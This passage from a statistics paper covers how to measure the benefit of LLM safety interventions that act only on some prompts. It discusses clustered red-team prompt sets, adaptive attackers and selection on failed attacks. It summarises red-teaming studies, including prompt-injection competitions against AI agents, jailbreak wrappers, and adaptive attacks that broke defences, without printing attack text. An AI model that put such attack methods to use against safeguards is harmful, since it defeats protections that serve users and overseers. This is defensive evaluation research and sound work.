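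They also compared requests that named a tool with requests that stated only a goal. For GPT-5.2, naming the tool raised the rate of forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three fields and lowered it by 19 points in human resources. The change of sign could be due to selection. They chose GPT-5.2 for this analysis, which they label exploratory, because it alone showed a significant overall effect of wording (p = 0.018). If wording had no effect, at least one of six models would have a p-value that low about 10% of the time. Six models and six fields also allow 36 comparisons, of which about two would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors by chance. The 63 runs for each wording in each field were seven scenarios repeated nine times each, so the real standard errors are probably larger than the usual formula gives.

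*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that instructing agents to behave ethically had opposite effects in English and Japanese. The study used 150 preregistered simulations of conversations among ten agents and varied how many agents received the instructions. With more instructed agents, an index of harmful group behaviour fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.77 in Japanese (p = 0.038). The evidence for harm in Japanese is much weaker than the evidence for benefit in English, and in a later test with three model families, the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The index also measures the behaviour of a whole group, so the result may not apply to single answers.

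Fukui then extended the experiment to 16 languages and found that the instructions had the expected benefit in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight. This division groups the languages by their results, so a developer who switched the instructions off in the second group and used the same simulations to estimate the gain would overstate it.

### Safeguards that act on only some prompts

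*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several safeguards that already include a targeting rule. CAST steers a model towards refusal only when its activations match a chosen pattern, and SafeSwitch does so when a probe of the model's internal state indicates danger. These rules select prompts that seem harmful, but the intervention doesn't always help on those prompts. In the running example, a good harm detector would flag direct requests, where the model is already safe 95% of the time and the intervention doesn't help.

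*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a safeguard in which a detector switches on steering. Attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time without the safeguard and 1.5% with it when scored by one judge model, and 78.0% and 2.0% when scored by another. The detector never fired on two standard sets of harmless questions. An early version fired on 78% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, but this fell to zero after the designers added difficult harmless examples.

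When the detector does not fire, the model runs as it would without the safeguard, so the effect is exactly zero. If harmless answers vary in quality and the outcome reflects this, the result is an exceptional law by design. But the developer can identify these prompts by including the detector's output in W. The developer can then set the gain to zero on them without estimating it, and learn a subgroup only among the prompts that trigger the detector. The kink is then a problem only if steering has no effect on some of the remaining prompts.

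*AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a steering vector that is nearly zero on harmless prompts. This is harder to deal with than exactly zero, because the vector may have a small effect of unknown sign on every harmless prompt. Many such effects can add up to enough regret to make the upper limit of an interval too low.

If the detector is fixed before the test, the safeguard is a single rule, so an ordinary confidence interval from fresh prompts covers its gain over the baseline when enough prompts trigger the detector. As with a learned subgroup, the interval's lower limit is also valid for the targeting gain. The safeguard's gain depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, cutting the attacks' success rate from 96.0% to 1.5% raises the population's safe rate by only 0.09 percentage points.

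### Intervals for the targeting gain

These experiments report confidence intervals for average effects, effects within categories, or attack success rates, but none reports one for the targeting gain. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* comes close to learning a targeting rule, since it estimates how an instruction's effect varies with the query, but the outcome it measures is task performance. The table shows how much of the subgroup differences in the main experiments could be due to selection.

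| Experiment | Subgroups | Chosen before the results? | Scored on fresh prompts? | Could selection alone explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Clusters, each with a learned description | Clusters yes, descriptions no | Yes | No, apart from about 5% false findings |
| Afrasyab | Kinds of missing information | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Safe and unsafe requests | Yes | Not needed | No |
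| Yuan and colleagues | Apparent intent | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Tan and colleagues; Braun and colleagues | Questions that moved the wrong way | No | Vectors yes, sorting no | Not the reversals, but a gain from dropping those questions could be |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Wording effect by field | No | No | Yes |
| Fukui | English and Japanese | Yes | Not needed | No |

The published figures from the clinical experiment are enough to calculate a rough interval. Its five kinds of question can form 31 non-empty subgroups. The method that covers every subgroup at once, with a simple correction for multiple comparisons, uses 3.15 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the five estimates are independent, the resulting 95% interval for the targeting gain runs from about 20 to 29 points. It applies to safety alone, averaged over the four models, and to a population with the same mix of questions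 as the test. It also assumes that the judge's labels are correct. When Afrasyab had a second model judge the same answers, the average gain was 13.1 points, well below the interval.

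## How red-team prompts are collected, and which assumptions that breaks

The theorems behind all of these intervals assume that the prompts are independent draws from one fixed population, and that the developer wants to know the gain in that same population. Luedtke and van der Laan start from these assumptions, which suit patients in a trial reasonably well but rarely suit red-team data. A few people write most of the attacks, templates turn one idea into hundreds of prompts, attackers build on whatever worked before, and curators often keep only the successful attacks. Some of these violations are easy to correct for, but others require new proofs.

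### How the prompt sets come about

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. By a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), this is equivalent to at most about 77 equally active workers. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some repeatedly filled in the blanks of a single template.

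Competitions produce larger sets with the same imbalance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as emails or web pages. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers removed exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. One person contributed 63 almost identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

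Researchers also multiply prompts on purpose. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) puts each of 520 harmful requests into six attack wrappers, which makes 3,120 prompts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an industry consortium's benchmark that combined 725 sentence fragments with templates, and acknowledges that this method scales well but lacks diversity.

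Other prompt sets combine earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes 69,454 requests from public red-team collections, 70% of them from a single source.

Curators then filter the attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues kept 2,679 successes, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario.

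### A thousand prompts from fifty templates

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, made by filling 50 templates with 20 requests each. If the scores of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7.

The set then carries as much information as 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent prompts, so a correct interval is 2.6 times as wide as the one from the usual formula. The usual formula's supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 55% of the time.

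Adding more requests to the same templates hardly helps:

| Prompts | Templates | Equivalent number of independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 769 |

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the usual one for a mathematics test with 250 questions, each given in ten languages. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

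For an intervention, the relevant correlation is between the scores that measure the gain, not between the safe and unsafe labels. In a coin-toss test, the scores can be much less correlated than the labels. Take role-play prompts alone, with safe rates of 60% without the intervention and 80% with it, and suppose that the effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 20 points. The scores have a variance of 0.80, and differences between templates account for 0.04 of it, so the correlation is 0.05 and the 1,000 prompts are worth about 510 independent ones. A filter's effect may be closer to all-or-nothing. If one template in five always breaks the model without the filter and never breaks it with the filter, and the filter changes nothing on the rest, the correlation is 0.2 and the prompts are worth about 210 independent ones.

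Prompts written by the same person form a cluster, just as prompts built from the same template do. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents succeeded, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The usual formula gives an interval this wide for about 90,000 independent attempts. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of just 0.01, and the most active people made as large a share of these attempts as they did of all attempts in the competition, the interval would have to be about four times as wide.

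Miller adapts a standard correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score of prompt i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same cluster. When the scores within clusters are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero and the result is close to that of the usual formula. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, makes the correction easy to apply.

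The correction needs many clusters, however many prompts they contain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a test has fewer than a few hundred datapoints. With clustered prompts, the templates are the datapoints, so 50 templates is a small sample, and a developer who learns on half of them has only 25 left for scoring.

### Splitting by template

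Clusters also undermine the separation between learning and scoring. Suppose an intervention's effect on the safe rate varies across templates, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points, and cannot be predicted for a new template. Then no subgroup has a gain on new templates. But if the covariates are an embedding, a learner can identify the 50 templates in the test.

If the developer randomly splits the 1,000 prompts in half, each template has about ten prompts in each half. The learner picks the templates on which the intervention did well in the first half. If the safe rate is 80% in both conditions, the second half then shows an average gain of about 5 points. The gain is real for those 50 templates but zero for new ones. Assigning each template entirely to one half removes the error, because the scores then come from templates that were not used to train the learner.

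A developer can keep related prompts in the same set only with a record of which prompts are related. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on a later MLCommons benchmark, describes a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, drawn at random from one pool. Three suppliers wrote the prompts and could include variants of a seed prompt, so a developer who used one set for learning and the other for scoring could have variants of the same seed in both. However, MLCommons required suppliers to submit the templates behind such variants, so its staff could split the pool by seed.

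When every request appears in every wrapper, splitting the set into two parts that share no requests or wrappers discards many of the prompts. With 520 requests and six wrappers, a developer could learn from half of the requests in three of the wrappers and score the other requests in the other three. That leaves 780 prompts for learning and 780 for scoring, and discards half of the set. Econometricians' standard errors for data clustered in two directions need many clusters in each direction, and six wrappers are too few. A developer who cares only about those six wrappers can treat them as fixed kinds of prompt and cluster by request alone.

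If templates are independent draws, existing theory covers a single split by template. A subgroup learned on one half is a fixed rule when the developer scores it on the other half. If the scoring half contains many templates, the clustered standard error gives a valid interval for the subgroup's gain. The lower limit of that interval is also a valid lower limit for the targeting gain.

The sequential estimator's proof treats every prompt as a fresh draw given the earlier ones, which is false if the learner has already seen another prompt from the same template. The developer can fix this by shuffling whole templates, adding up the scores within each one, and estimating the variance of these totals. If all templates have the same number of prompts, the theorem then applies with the number of templates in place of n. The errors in the estimated effects must therefore shrink quickly as the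 number of templates grows, which is much harder to achieve with 50 templates than with 1,000 independent prompts. If templates differ in size, the average gain per prompt is a ratio of two random totals, and a proof would have to account for the error in the denominator.

### Attackers who read the answers

Whitehouse and colleagues prove their theorem for adaptive experiments in which the assignment of treatments may depend on earlier results, but the people who arrive are still independent draws from one distribution. Red-teaming is also adaptive, but there the prompts themselves depend on earlier results, because an attacker reads the model's answer and uses it to write the next prompt.

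The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe encouraged this. Participants saw each response immediately and could revise an attack before submitting it for judging. Successes against two of the models rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. Automated red-teaming can do the same without people, for example by refining an attack over many rounds or recombining attacks with genetic algorithms.

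The running example shows how adaptation changes the result. Suppose attackers use only role-play and ciphers. They repeat the same kind of attack after an unsafe response and switch to the other kind after a safe one. The intervention raises the safe rate on role-play from 60% to 80% and leaves it at 50% on ciphers. In the long run, 45% of the prompts are role-play if the intervention is always off and 38% if it is always on, because attackers abandon role-play sooner when it fails more often. If a coin toss decides for each prompt, the share is 42%. The same intervention then has three different measured gains:

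| What the developer does | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| Replays prompts that attackers wrote against the baseline | 9.1 points |
| Tosses a coin for each prompt while attackers adapt | 8.3 points |
| Compares the intervention always on with always off | 7.0 points |

Only the last figure measures the change that deployment would bring. The others leave out some or all of the attackers' shift to ciphers, which are more dangerous. Using the intervention only on role-play prompts would not prevent this shift, since the intervention has no effect on ciphers. The treatment of one prompt affects the prompts that follow, which violates the assumption of no interference.

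Ganguli and colleagues saw a similar contrast between fixed prompts and live attackers. In their earlier work on fixed prompts, showing the model 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations made its answers less toxic. But when crowdworkers attacked the models live, the model shown these examples was not significantly harder to attack than the plain model. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial, which could be true even if the attackers did not adapt. Dziemian and colleagues also point to a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and co-authors, in which adaptive attacks broke defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

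Martingale methods solve part of the problem. In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) construct intervals for the average value of a given rule while the population changes. The next prompt may depend on earlier prompts, as in a surge of questions about a news story, but not on earlier assignments or outcomes, as it does when an attacker reads the answers. When the condition fails, the intervals still cover the average value for the prompts that actually arrived, given the history that led to each. In the example, that average corresponds to the 8.3 points, not the 7.0.

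These intervals are also valid at every sample size simultaneously, so a developer can watch the results and stop at any time. This helps a red team that stops as soon as it has found enough failures, because an ordinary interval is invalid when the stopping time depends on the data. These intervals are usually wider than ordinary ones.

The method evaluates a given rule and does not search for the best subgroup. Waudby-Smith and colleagues say that it extends to the difference between two sequences of rules, but omit the derivation. A developer could then learn each subgroup from earlier prompts and score it on later ones, keeping the prompts in their original order. If the prompts were shuffled, as the sequential estimator does, a subgroup would be learned partly from later prompts that attackers had derived from the ones about to be scored. As with independent prompts, the lower limit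 would also be valid for the best possible gain. Here, that is the average over time of the best gains, given the same history.

An upper limit would require a proof that the average regret becomes small compared with 1/√n while the prompts keep changing. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) bounds the regret of a learning algorithm under a changing population, but it assumes that the probability of every context stays within a constant factor of its probability in a reference population. A type of attack that first appears halfway through the test breaks that assumption. If a new type appears after every 1,000 prompts and each adds the same total regret, the average regret never shrinks. A useful theorem would therefore have to assume a limit on how often new types of attack appear.

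The developer can remove the interference by collecting the attacks and fixing the list before tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether it gets the intervention. The attackers then can't react to the assignment, however they arrived at their prompts. The test measures the gain on that fixed list, but not how attackers would respond to the intervention.

To include that response, a developer can assign each attacker to one condition for the whole exercise and compare the groups. This would recover the 7.0 points if attackers in different groups do not share what they learn. Each person would have to stay in one group because, as Dziemian and colleagues note of their own participants, attackers can observe what worked on one model and adapt it for others. The developer must also fix the targeting rule beforehand, because the attackers respond to it. Each attacker now counts as one cluster,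 so even a competition with hundreds of people may give only a rough estimate. For example, the 464 participants described above were equivalent to at most about 64 equally active ones.

### Keeping only the prompts that failed

A benchmark of successful attacks contains prompts on which some model has already failed. Suppose every prompt gets an unsafe response 20% of the time. The developer runs each prompt once without the intervention and keeps only those that got an unsafe response, so the recorded failure rate on this set is 100%. The developer then runs the same prompts with an intervention that does nothing, and 20% of them get an unsafe response. The failure rate appears to fall by 80 points, but the entire drop comes from how the prompts were selected.

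Running both conditions afresh on the kept prompts removes the error. The baseline and the useless intervention then each fail on 20% of them, so the measured gain is zero apart from noise. The developer can use the recorded failure only to select the prompts, because reusing it as the baseline outcome would bring the error back.

The false gain is smaller when prompts differ in strength. If p is the probability that a prompt fails, and p varies between prompts, the failure rate on a fresh run of the kept prompts is

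E[p²]/E[p] = E[p] + Var(p)/E[p].

If success rates across prompts average 20% with a variance of 0.08, prompts selected because they succeeded once are expected to succeed 60% of the time when rerun, so the false gain is 40 points. Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks on the models that the attacks had originally broken. The success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and several others, which still allows a false gain of up to 50 points.

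Selection can be less obvious, as in the study by Ganguli and colleagues, where workers saw two responses at each turn and chose the more harmful one. If each response is independently unsafe 20% of the time, at least one of the two is unsafe 36% of the time. A developer who compared the chosen responses with single fresh responses would measure a 16-point gain even if the intervention did nothing. Conversely, if the red team attacked the protected model and kept only the successful attacks, comparing those records with fresh baseline responses would make the intervention look harmful.

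Even with fresh runs in both conditions, the selected prompts are a different population. In the running example, unsafe responses at baseline make up 40% for role-play, 5% for direct requests, 50% for ciphers and 10% for long documents. If prompts of the same kind are equally likely to fail, keeping only the failures changes the mix:

| | All prompts | Prompts that failed once |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 25% | 38% |
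| Direct request | 25% | 5% |
| Cipher | 25% | 48% |
| Long document | 25% | 10% |
| Average effect | 3.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Targeting gain | 5.0 points | 7.6 points |

The average effect more than doubles, mainly because role-play prompts, on which the intervention helps, are a larger share of the selected set. The rest of the rise comes from the smaller share of long documents, on which the intervention does harm. An intervention can do harm only on prompts where the baseline sometimes gives a safe response. If each prompt either always failed or never failed at baseline, the selected set would contain only prompts that always fail, and the data would show no harm. A developer who used such a set to decide where to switch the intervention on could conclude that it is safe to use everywhere.

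The existing theorems cover the gain in the selected population, if the selected prompts are otherwise independent. To recover the gain in the original population, the developer could weight each kept prompt by 1/p, where p is the probability that the prompt was kept. But p is unknown, and the weights are very large for prompts that rarely make the model fail. A simpler solution is to keep the unsuccessful attempts too and draw the test prompts at random from the full log.

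Filtering on the prompt alone is less of a problem. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* keeps only the requests that some of its sources had labelled harmful. Such a filter also changes the population of prompts, but it doesn't use the tested model's responses, so it creates no false gain even if the developer recorded only one baseline response to each prompt.

### From the test set to real traffic

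The mix of prompts in a benchmark is usually a design choice. Each of AILuminate's two sets has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories, whereas real users do not spread their requests evenly across hazards. In a 2024 paper, MLCommons warns that its prompts may match real use poorly, because it had no reliable data on that use. Dziemian and colleagues say that their success rates do not measure security in real deployment.

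If a developer knows how common each kind of prompt is in real traffic, reweighting can translate the result. The weight r(W) is the share of a kind in traffic divided by its share in the test, and the targeting gain in traffic is

E[r(W) × max(b(W), 0)],

where the mean is over the test population. The weights are never negative, so a kind of prompt that benefits in the test also benefits in traffic. Only the size of the gain changes.

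Suppose that traffic consists of 90% direct requests, 7% long documents, 2% role-play and 1% ciphers. The targeting gain falls from 5 points to 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. The average effect becomes 0.4 − 0.07 × 8 = −0.16 points. Applying the intervention to every prompt would therefore make the model slightly less safe, although it raised the safe rate by 3 points in the test.

Reweighting needs several things to hold:

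- **Known shares.** The developer must be able to sort real traffic into the same kinds as the test prompts. If the shares come from a sample, the interval must include their sampling error.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of prompt in traffic must appear in the test. With an embedding, some prompts in traffic may have almost no counterparts in the test, which makes their weights extreme.
- **Equal effects within a kind.** A role-play prompt from the red team must respond to the intervention, on average, as a role-play prompt from a real user does.

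If the weights are known and bounded, the proof for the sequential estimator needs little change. The developer multiplies each score by its weight, and the weighted score's mean, given the earlier prompts, is the learned subgroup's gain in traffic. The regret must also be small in traffic. If no weight exceeds 10, a margin condition that holds in the test with constant C also holds in traffic with constant 10C. Estimated weights would add another term to the influence function, and a proof would have to show that the interval accounts for it.

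No theorem can guarantee that an intervention has the same effect on all prompts of a kind, and the conditions of a competition make this doubtful. In the one Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off additional filters. A safety prompt that stops many attacks on an unfiltered model may add little where a filter already catches them. The developer therefore has to run the comparison on the system as deployed, with at least some prompts from real traffic.

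A fresh random sample from a log of real prompts solves several of these problems. The target population is the log itself, and because the developer chooses prompts from it at random, the draws are independent even if the log is full of repeated templates. The templates in the sample are the ones in the population, so learning and scoring no longer need a split by template. The sample also isn't selected on failure and needs no reweighting.

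The drawback is that a random sample contains few examples of rare attacks. A random sample of 2,000 prompts from the traffic above would contain about 40 role-play prompts, and the margin for the targeting gain would be about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gain of 0.4. The original test, with 500 role-play prompts, gives a margin of about 0.16 points after reweighting. A developer can combine the advantages of both methods by drawing 500 prompts of each kind at random from the log and weighting them by their known shares. The resulting interval applies to the period the log covers. If attackers change their methods after the intervention goes live, the developer needs a new sample, and the old one can't be used to predict how large the change will be.

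## How safety outcomes are scored, and which assumptions that breaks

The theorems assume each patient has one outcome, observed under one treatment and measured without error. A language model can answer the same prompt many times, with and without the intervention, which can make estimates more precise. But many prompts get the same verdict every time. The verdict also usually comes from another model, whose mistakes can make a useless intervention look beneficial, however large the test is.

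### Running every prompt both ways

As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out, nobody can undo a medical treatment to draw another independent sample from the same patient. With a model, a developer can run each prompt in two separate conversations. Let Y₁ be the score with the intervention, Y₀ the score without it, and Δ = Y₁ − Y₀. The mean of Δ among prompts with covariates W is b(W), so the sequential estimator's score for prompt j becomes

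1[b̂ⱼ(w) > 0] × Δⱼ.

The estimated gain for a subgroup learned on other prompts is the sum of the paired differences inside the subgroup, divided by the total number of scored prompts. Calculating it requires no assignment probabilities or predicted outcomes. The martingale argument still works because each prompt is a fresh draw given the earlier ones.

The gain in precision depends on how much the two scores have in common:

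Var(Δ) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

If all role-play prompts in the running example are equally hard, the covariance is zero and pairing only doubles the number of responses. If some always fail at baseline and the rest never do, pairing also removes the noise from one condition having harder prompts than the other. The table gives the margin of error when the subgroup contains only role-play prompts.

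| Test | Prompts | Responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 points |
| Coin toss | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.4 points |
| Paired, all role-play prompts equally hard | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1.4 points |
| Paired, each prompt always or never fails, and the intervention only repairs failures | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 points |

Real interventions probably lie between the last two rows. In Afrasyab's clinical experiment, the wrapper improved 348 of 1,200 pairs and worsened 52, which gives Δ a variance of 0.27. Two separate sets of questions with the same unsafe rates would have given a variance of 0.44, so the experiment would have needed about 60% more responses to reach the same precision without pairing.

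The kink at zero remains with pairing, because the developer still keeps only the kinds of prompt with a positive estimated effect. In the earlier test of a useless intervention, with 400 prompts per condition in four kinds, the average false gain was 2.3 points. If the developer runs the same 400 prompts under both conditions and each prompt's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the false gain falls to 1.6 points. But the standard error falls in the same proportion, so the interval excludes zero as often as before.

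### One run per prompt and the 16% trap

Developers with paired runs may also be tempted to treat each prompt as its own subgroup. If the intervention does nothing and each answer is independently safe 80% of the time, 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) will look like improvements by chance. A developer who applies the intervention only to those prompts, and scores it on the same answers, will report a gain of 16 percentage points from targeting when the true gain is zero.

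Repeating the runs shrinks this error slowly. If the developer averages several runs of each prompt in each condition and keeps the prompts with a positive average difference, the false gain is:

| Runs per prompt in each condition | False gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 points |
| 5 | 9.5 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points |

A better use of ten runs is to choose prompts on five of them and score the choice on the other five, so that the false gain averages zero. But as with the steering reversals, the developer can apply the choice to new prompts only if the covariates predict it.

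A developer can catch the mistake by comparing two samples of answers from the baseline model. If the analysis shows a gain of 16 points between them, that gain is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

### What repeated runs can and cannot buy

With N prompts and K runs of each prompt in each condition, the variance of the estimated average effect is

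(1/N) × (V₁ + V₂/K),

where V₁ is the variance of the true effect between prompts, and V₂ is the variance of Δ between runs of the same prompt. Wang calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. More runs reduce only the second term.

Suppose the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, so V₁ is 0.04, and V₂ is 0.32. Going from one run per prompt to ten cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.2, but going from ten to a hundred cuts it only by a factor of 1.3, because the choice of prompts then causes most of the error. For the same number of responses, running ten times as many independent prompts once each always gives a standard error at least as small as running each prompt ten times. Repeated runs make sense when responses are easy to generate but new prompts are hard to get, as with attacks that people write by hand.

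Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analyst ignored the pairing, and by about 8 if the analyst used it. If the analyst also averaged over many runs, 2 to 4 points were enough. Wang used only data from tests of correctness and leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

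To measure how safety verdicts vary, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using four temperatures (settings for how random the answers are) and five random seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, only 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs, so extra runs are informative on a minority of prompts.

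Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts changed label across the five seeds, partly because the judge was inconsistent. On another coding test, Wang found that lowering the temperature reduced the noise between runs but increased the noise between questions, leaving the total about the same. Lowering the temperature also changes the average score, so a test at temperature zero does not measure the gain for a product that runs at a higher temperature.

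Replacing the scores from repeated runs with a majority verdict also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose every role-play prompt gets a safe answer 60% of the time at baseline and 80% with the intervention. With enough runs, the majority verdict is "safe" in both conditions, so the 20-point effect disappears. The developer should average the scores instead.

### Prompts whose verdict never changes

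Harmful requests that the model refuses every time, with or without the intervention, fall under the exemption in Theorem 1 and do not cause a kink. In a paired test, prompts whose two verdicts always agree are also exempt by the same argument, even if those verdicts differ from prompt to prompt. If the intervention is a filter on finished answers, a developer can use this by generating one answer and scoring it with and without the filter. Δ is then exactly zero wherever the filter does not fire. If the developer generates two separate answers, the answers may differ by chance, and the kink returns.

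A prompt can get 20 identical verdicts even if its variance is not zero. If a prompt fails 13.9% of the time, 20 independent runs will all be safe 5% of the time. Many of Larsen's stable prompts could therefore have a failure rate of several percent.

Constant verdicts are a bigger problem for proofs that assume a minimum variance for every kind of prompt, as Whitehouse and colleagues do in their work on adaptive experiments. In a coin-toss test, this assumption is stronger than necessary for their scores, which do not subtract a predicted outcome. A response that is always safe still scores 2 or −2, depending on the coin. In a paired test it always scores 0, because pairing removes the noise that could have kept the variance above zero. A proof would have to assume instead that every allowed subgroup contains a minimum share of prompts whose verdicts can differ.

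In the extreme case, the intervention changes no verdict in the test, so every Δ is zero. The estimate and its standard error are then also zero, and the usual interval is a single point. That interval happens to be right if the true gain is zero, but it would look the same if the intervention prevented one failure in 10,000 prompts.

### Rare failures and small samples

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes the same collapse for a single model that gets every question right or every question wrong. In its simulations, which drew the true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Coverage is worse when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test with 100 prompts contains no failures 37% of the time, so these intervals miss the true rate at least that often.

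The paper recommends Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 1, or Bayesian intervals, and particularly Bayesian ones for paired comparisons of two models. The Bayesian intervals did well in its simulations even with very few questions. The main simulations favoured them by drawing the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, but they generally did no worse than the usual intervals under other distributions. However, the Bayesian method does not remove the kink in max(b, 0). If the true effect for some kind of prompt is zero and the prior is nearly flat, the Bayesian estimate of max(b, 0) averages 0.56 standard errors, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary estimate.

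Paired tests allow a simple upper limit that needs neither a normal approximation nor a margin condition. For any kind of prompt, b(W) is the chance that Δ is 1 minus the chance that it is −1. It therefore cannot exceed the chance that Δ is 1, and averaging over prompts gives

targeting gain ≤ Pr{Δ = 1}.

An exact binomial upper limit on the share of improved pairs is then also valid for the targeting gain. If none of 2,000 independent prompts improves, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or 0.15 percentage points, and the interval from 0 to 0.15 has at least 95% coverage. The limit is useful only when verdicts rarely change, and in the 16% trap it would be above 16 percentage points.

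A developer can run an exact lower test on a subgroup that was fixed in advance or learned on other prompts. If the intervention has no average effect in the subgroup, each changed verdict is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration. The probability that five changed verdicts are all improvements is then 1/32, or 3.1%, and for six it is 1.6%. A developer therefore needs at least six changed verdicts to claim a gain at the 2.5% level, no matter how many prompts are in the test.

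Such evidence requires many prompts when failures are rare. Suppose the model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the intervention halves that rate. If the answers in the two conditions are independent, a paired test needs about 47,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000 prompts, the developer would see about two failures without the intervention and one with it.

### Setting the variance floor

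Luedtke and van der Laan keep the sequential interval from collapsing by setting a floor δ on the estimated standard deviations, but they leave the choice of δ open. Each paired score is 1, −1 or 0, so its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the share of scored prompts that are in the subgroup and whose verdict changed. A floor of δ therefore makes the interval at least as wide as it would be if δ²n of the n scored prompts were in the subgroup and had changed verdicts.

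With 1,800 scored prompts, a floor of δ = 0.1 corresponds to 18 changed verdicts. A floor of δ = 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 changed verdicts, which gives no real protection. Luedtke and van der Laan's simulations do not show which floor suits rare failures, because good and bad outcomes were both common in all six populations.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to choose δ before the test so that δ²n is about 20, since the normal approximation is poor for smaller counts. With 1,800 scored prompts, this gives δ = 0.105 and a margin of at least 0.49 points. A developer who cares about smaller gains needs more prompts or the exact limits above. Lowering the floor instead would narrow the interval without adding evidence.

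The rule has no proof. Luedtke and van der Laan's argument for the version with added noise keeps δ fixed as n grows. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the implied number of changed verdicts stays at 20 however large n gets, so the normal approximation never becomes exact. A proof that lets δ shrink would need δ to fall more slowly than 1/√n and the regret to be small compared with δ/√n.

### How much the judge's wording matters

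These calculations assume the verdicts are correct. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much verdicts depend on the instructions to the judge. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged the same answers under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Across those prompts, the share of answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1.

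The judge's wording also changed how models compared. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32 points above it under another. GLM-5's was 7.2 points above Claude Sonnet 4-6's under one wording and 1.8 points below it under another. An intervention may also change the style of a model's answers, so the judge's wording could similarly change the size or sign of the intervention's measured effect.

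Across the 12 wordings, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests but by less than 6 for every other category. For harassment it did not change at all, because the judge never labelled an answer to those 25 requests as harmful. Zhang collected no human labels, so the experiment does not show which wording is most accurate.

### How a judge creates a false subgroup

Some judge errors do little harm. Suppose the judge labels a share u of unsafe answers and a share f of safe answers as unsafe. If both shares are the same with and without the intervention, the measured effect is (u − f) × b(W). With u = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true effect of 20 points is measured as 16. As long as u is larger than f, every effect keeps its sign and the targeting gain is underestimated, so its lower limit remains valid.

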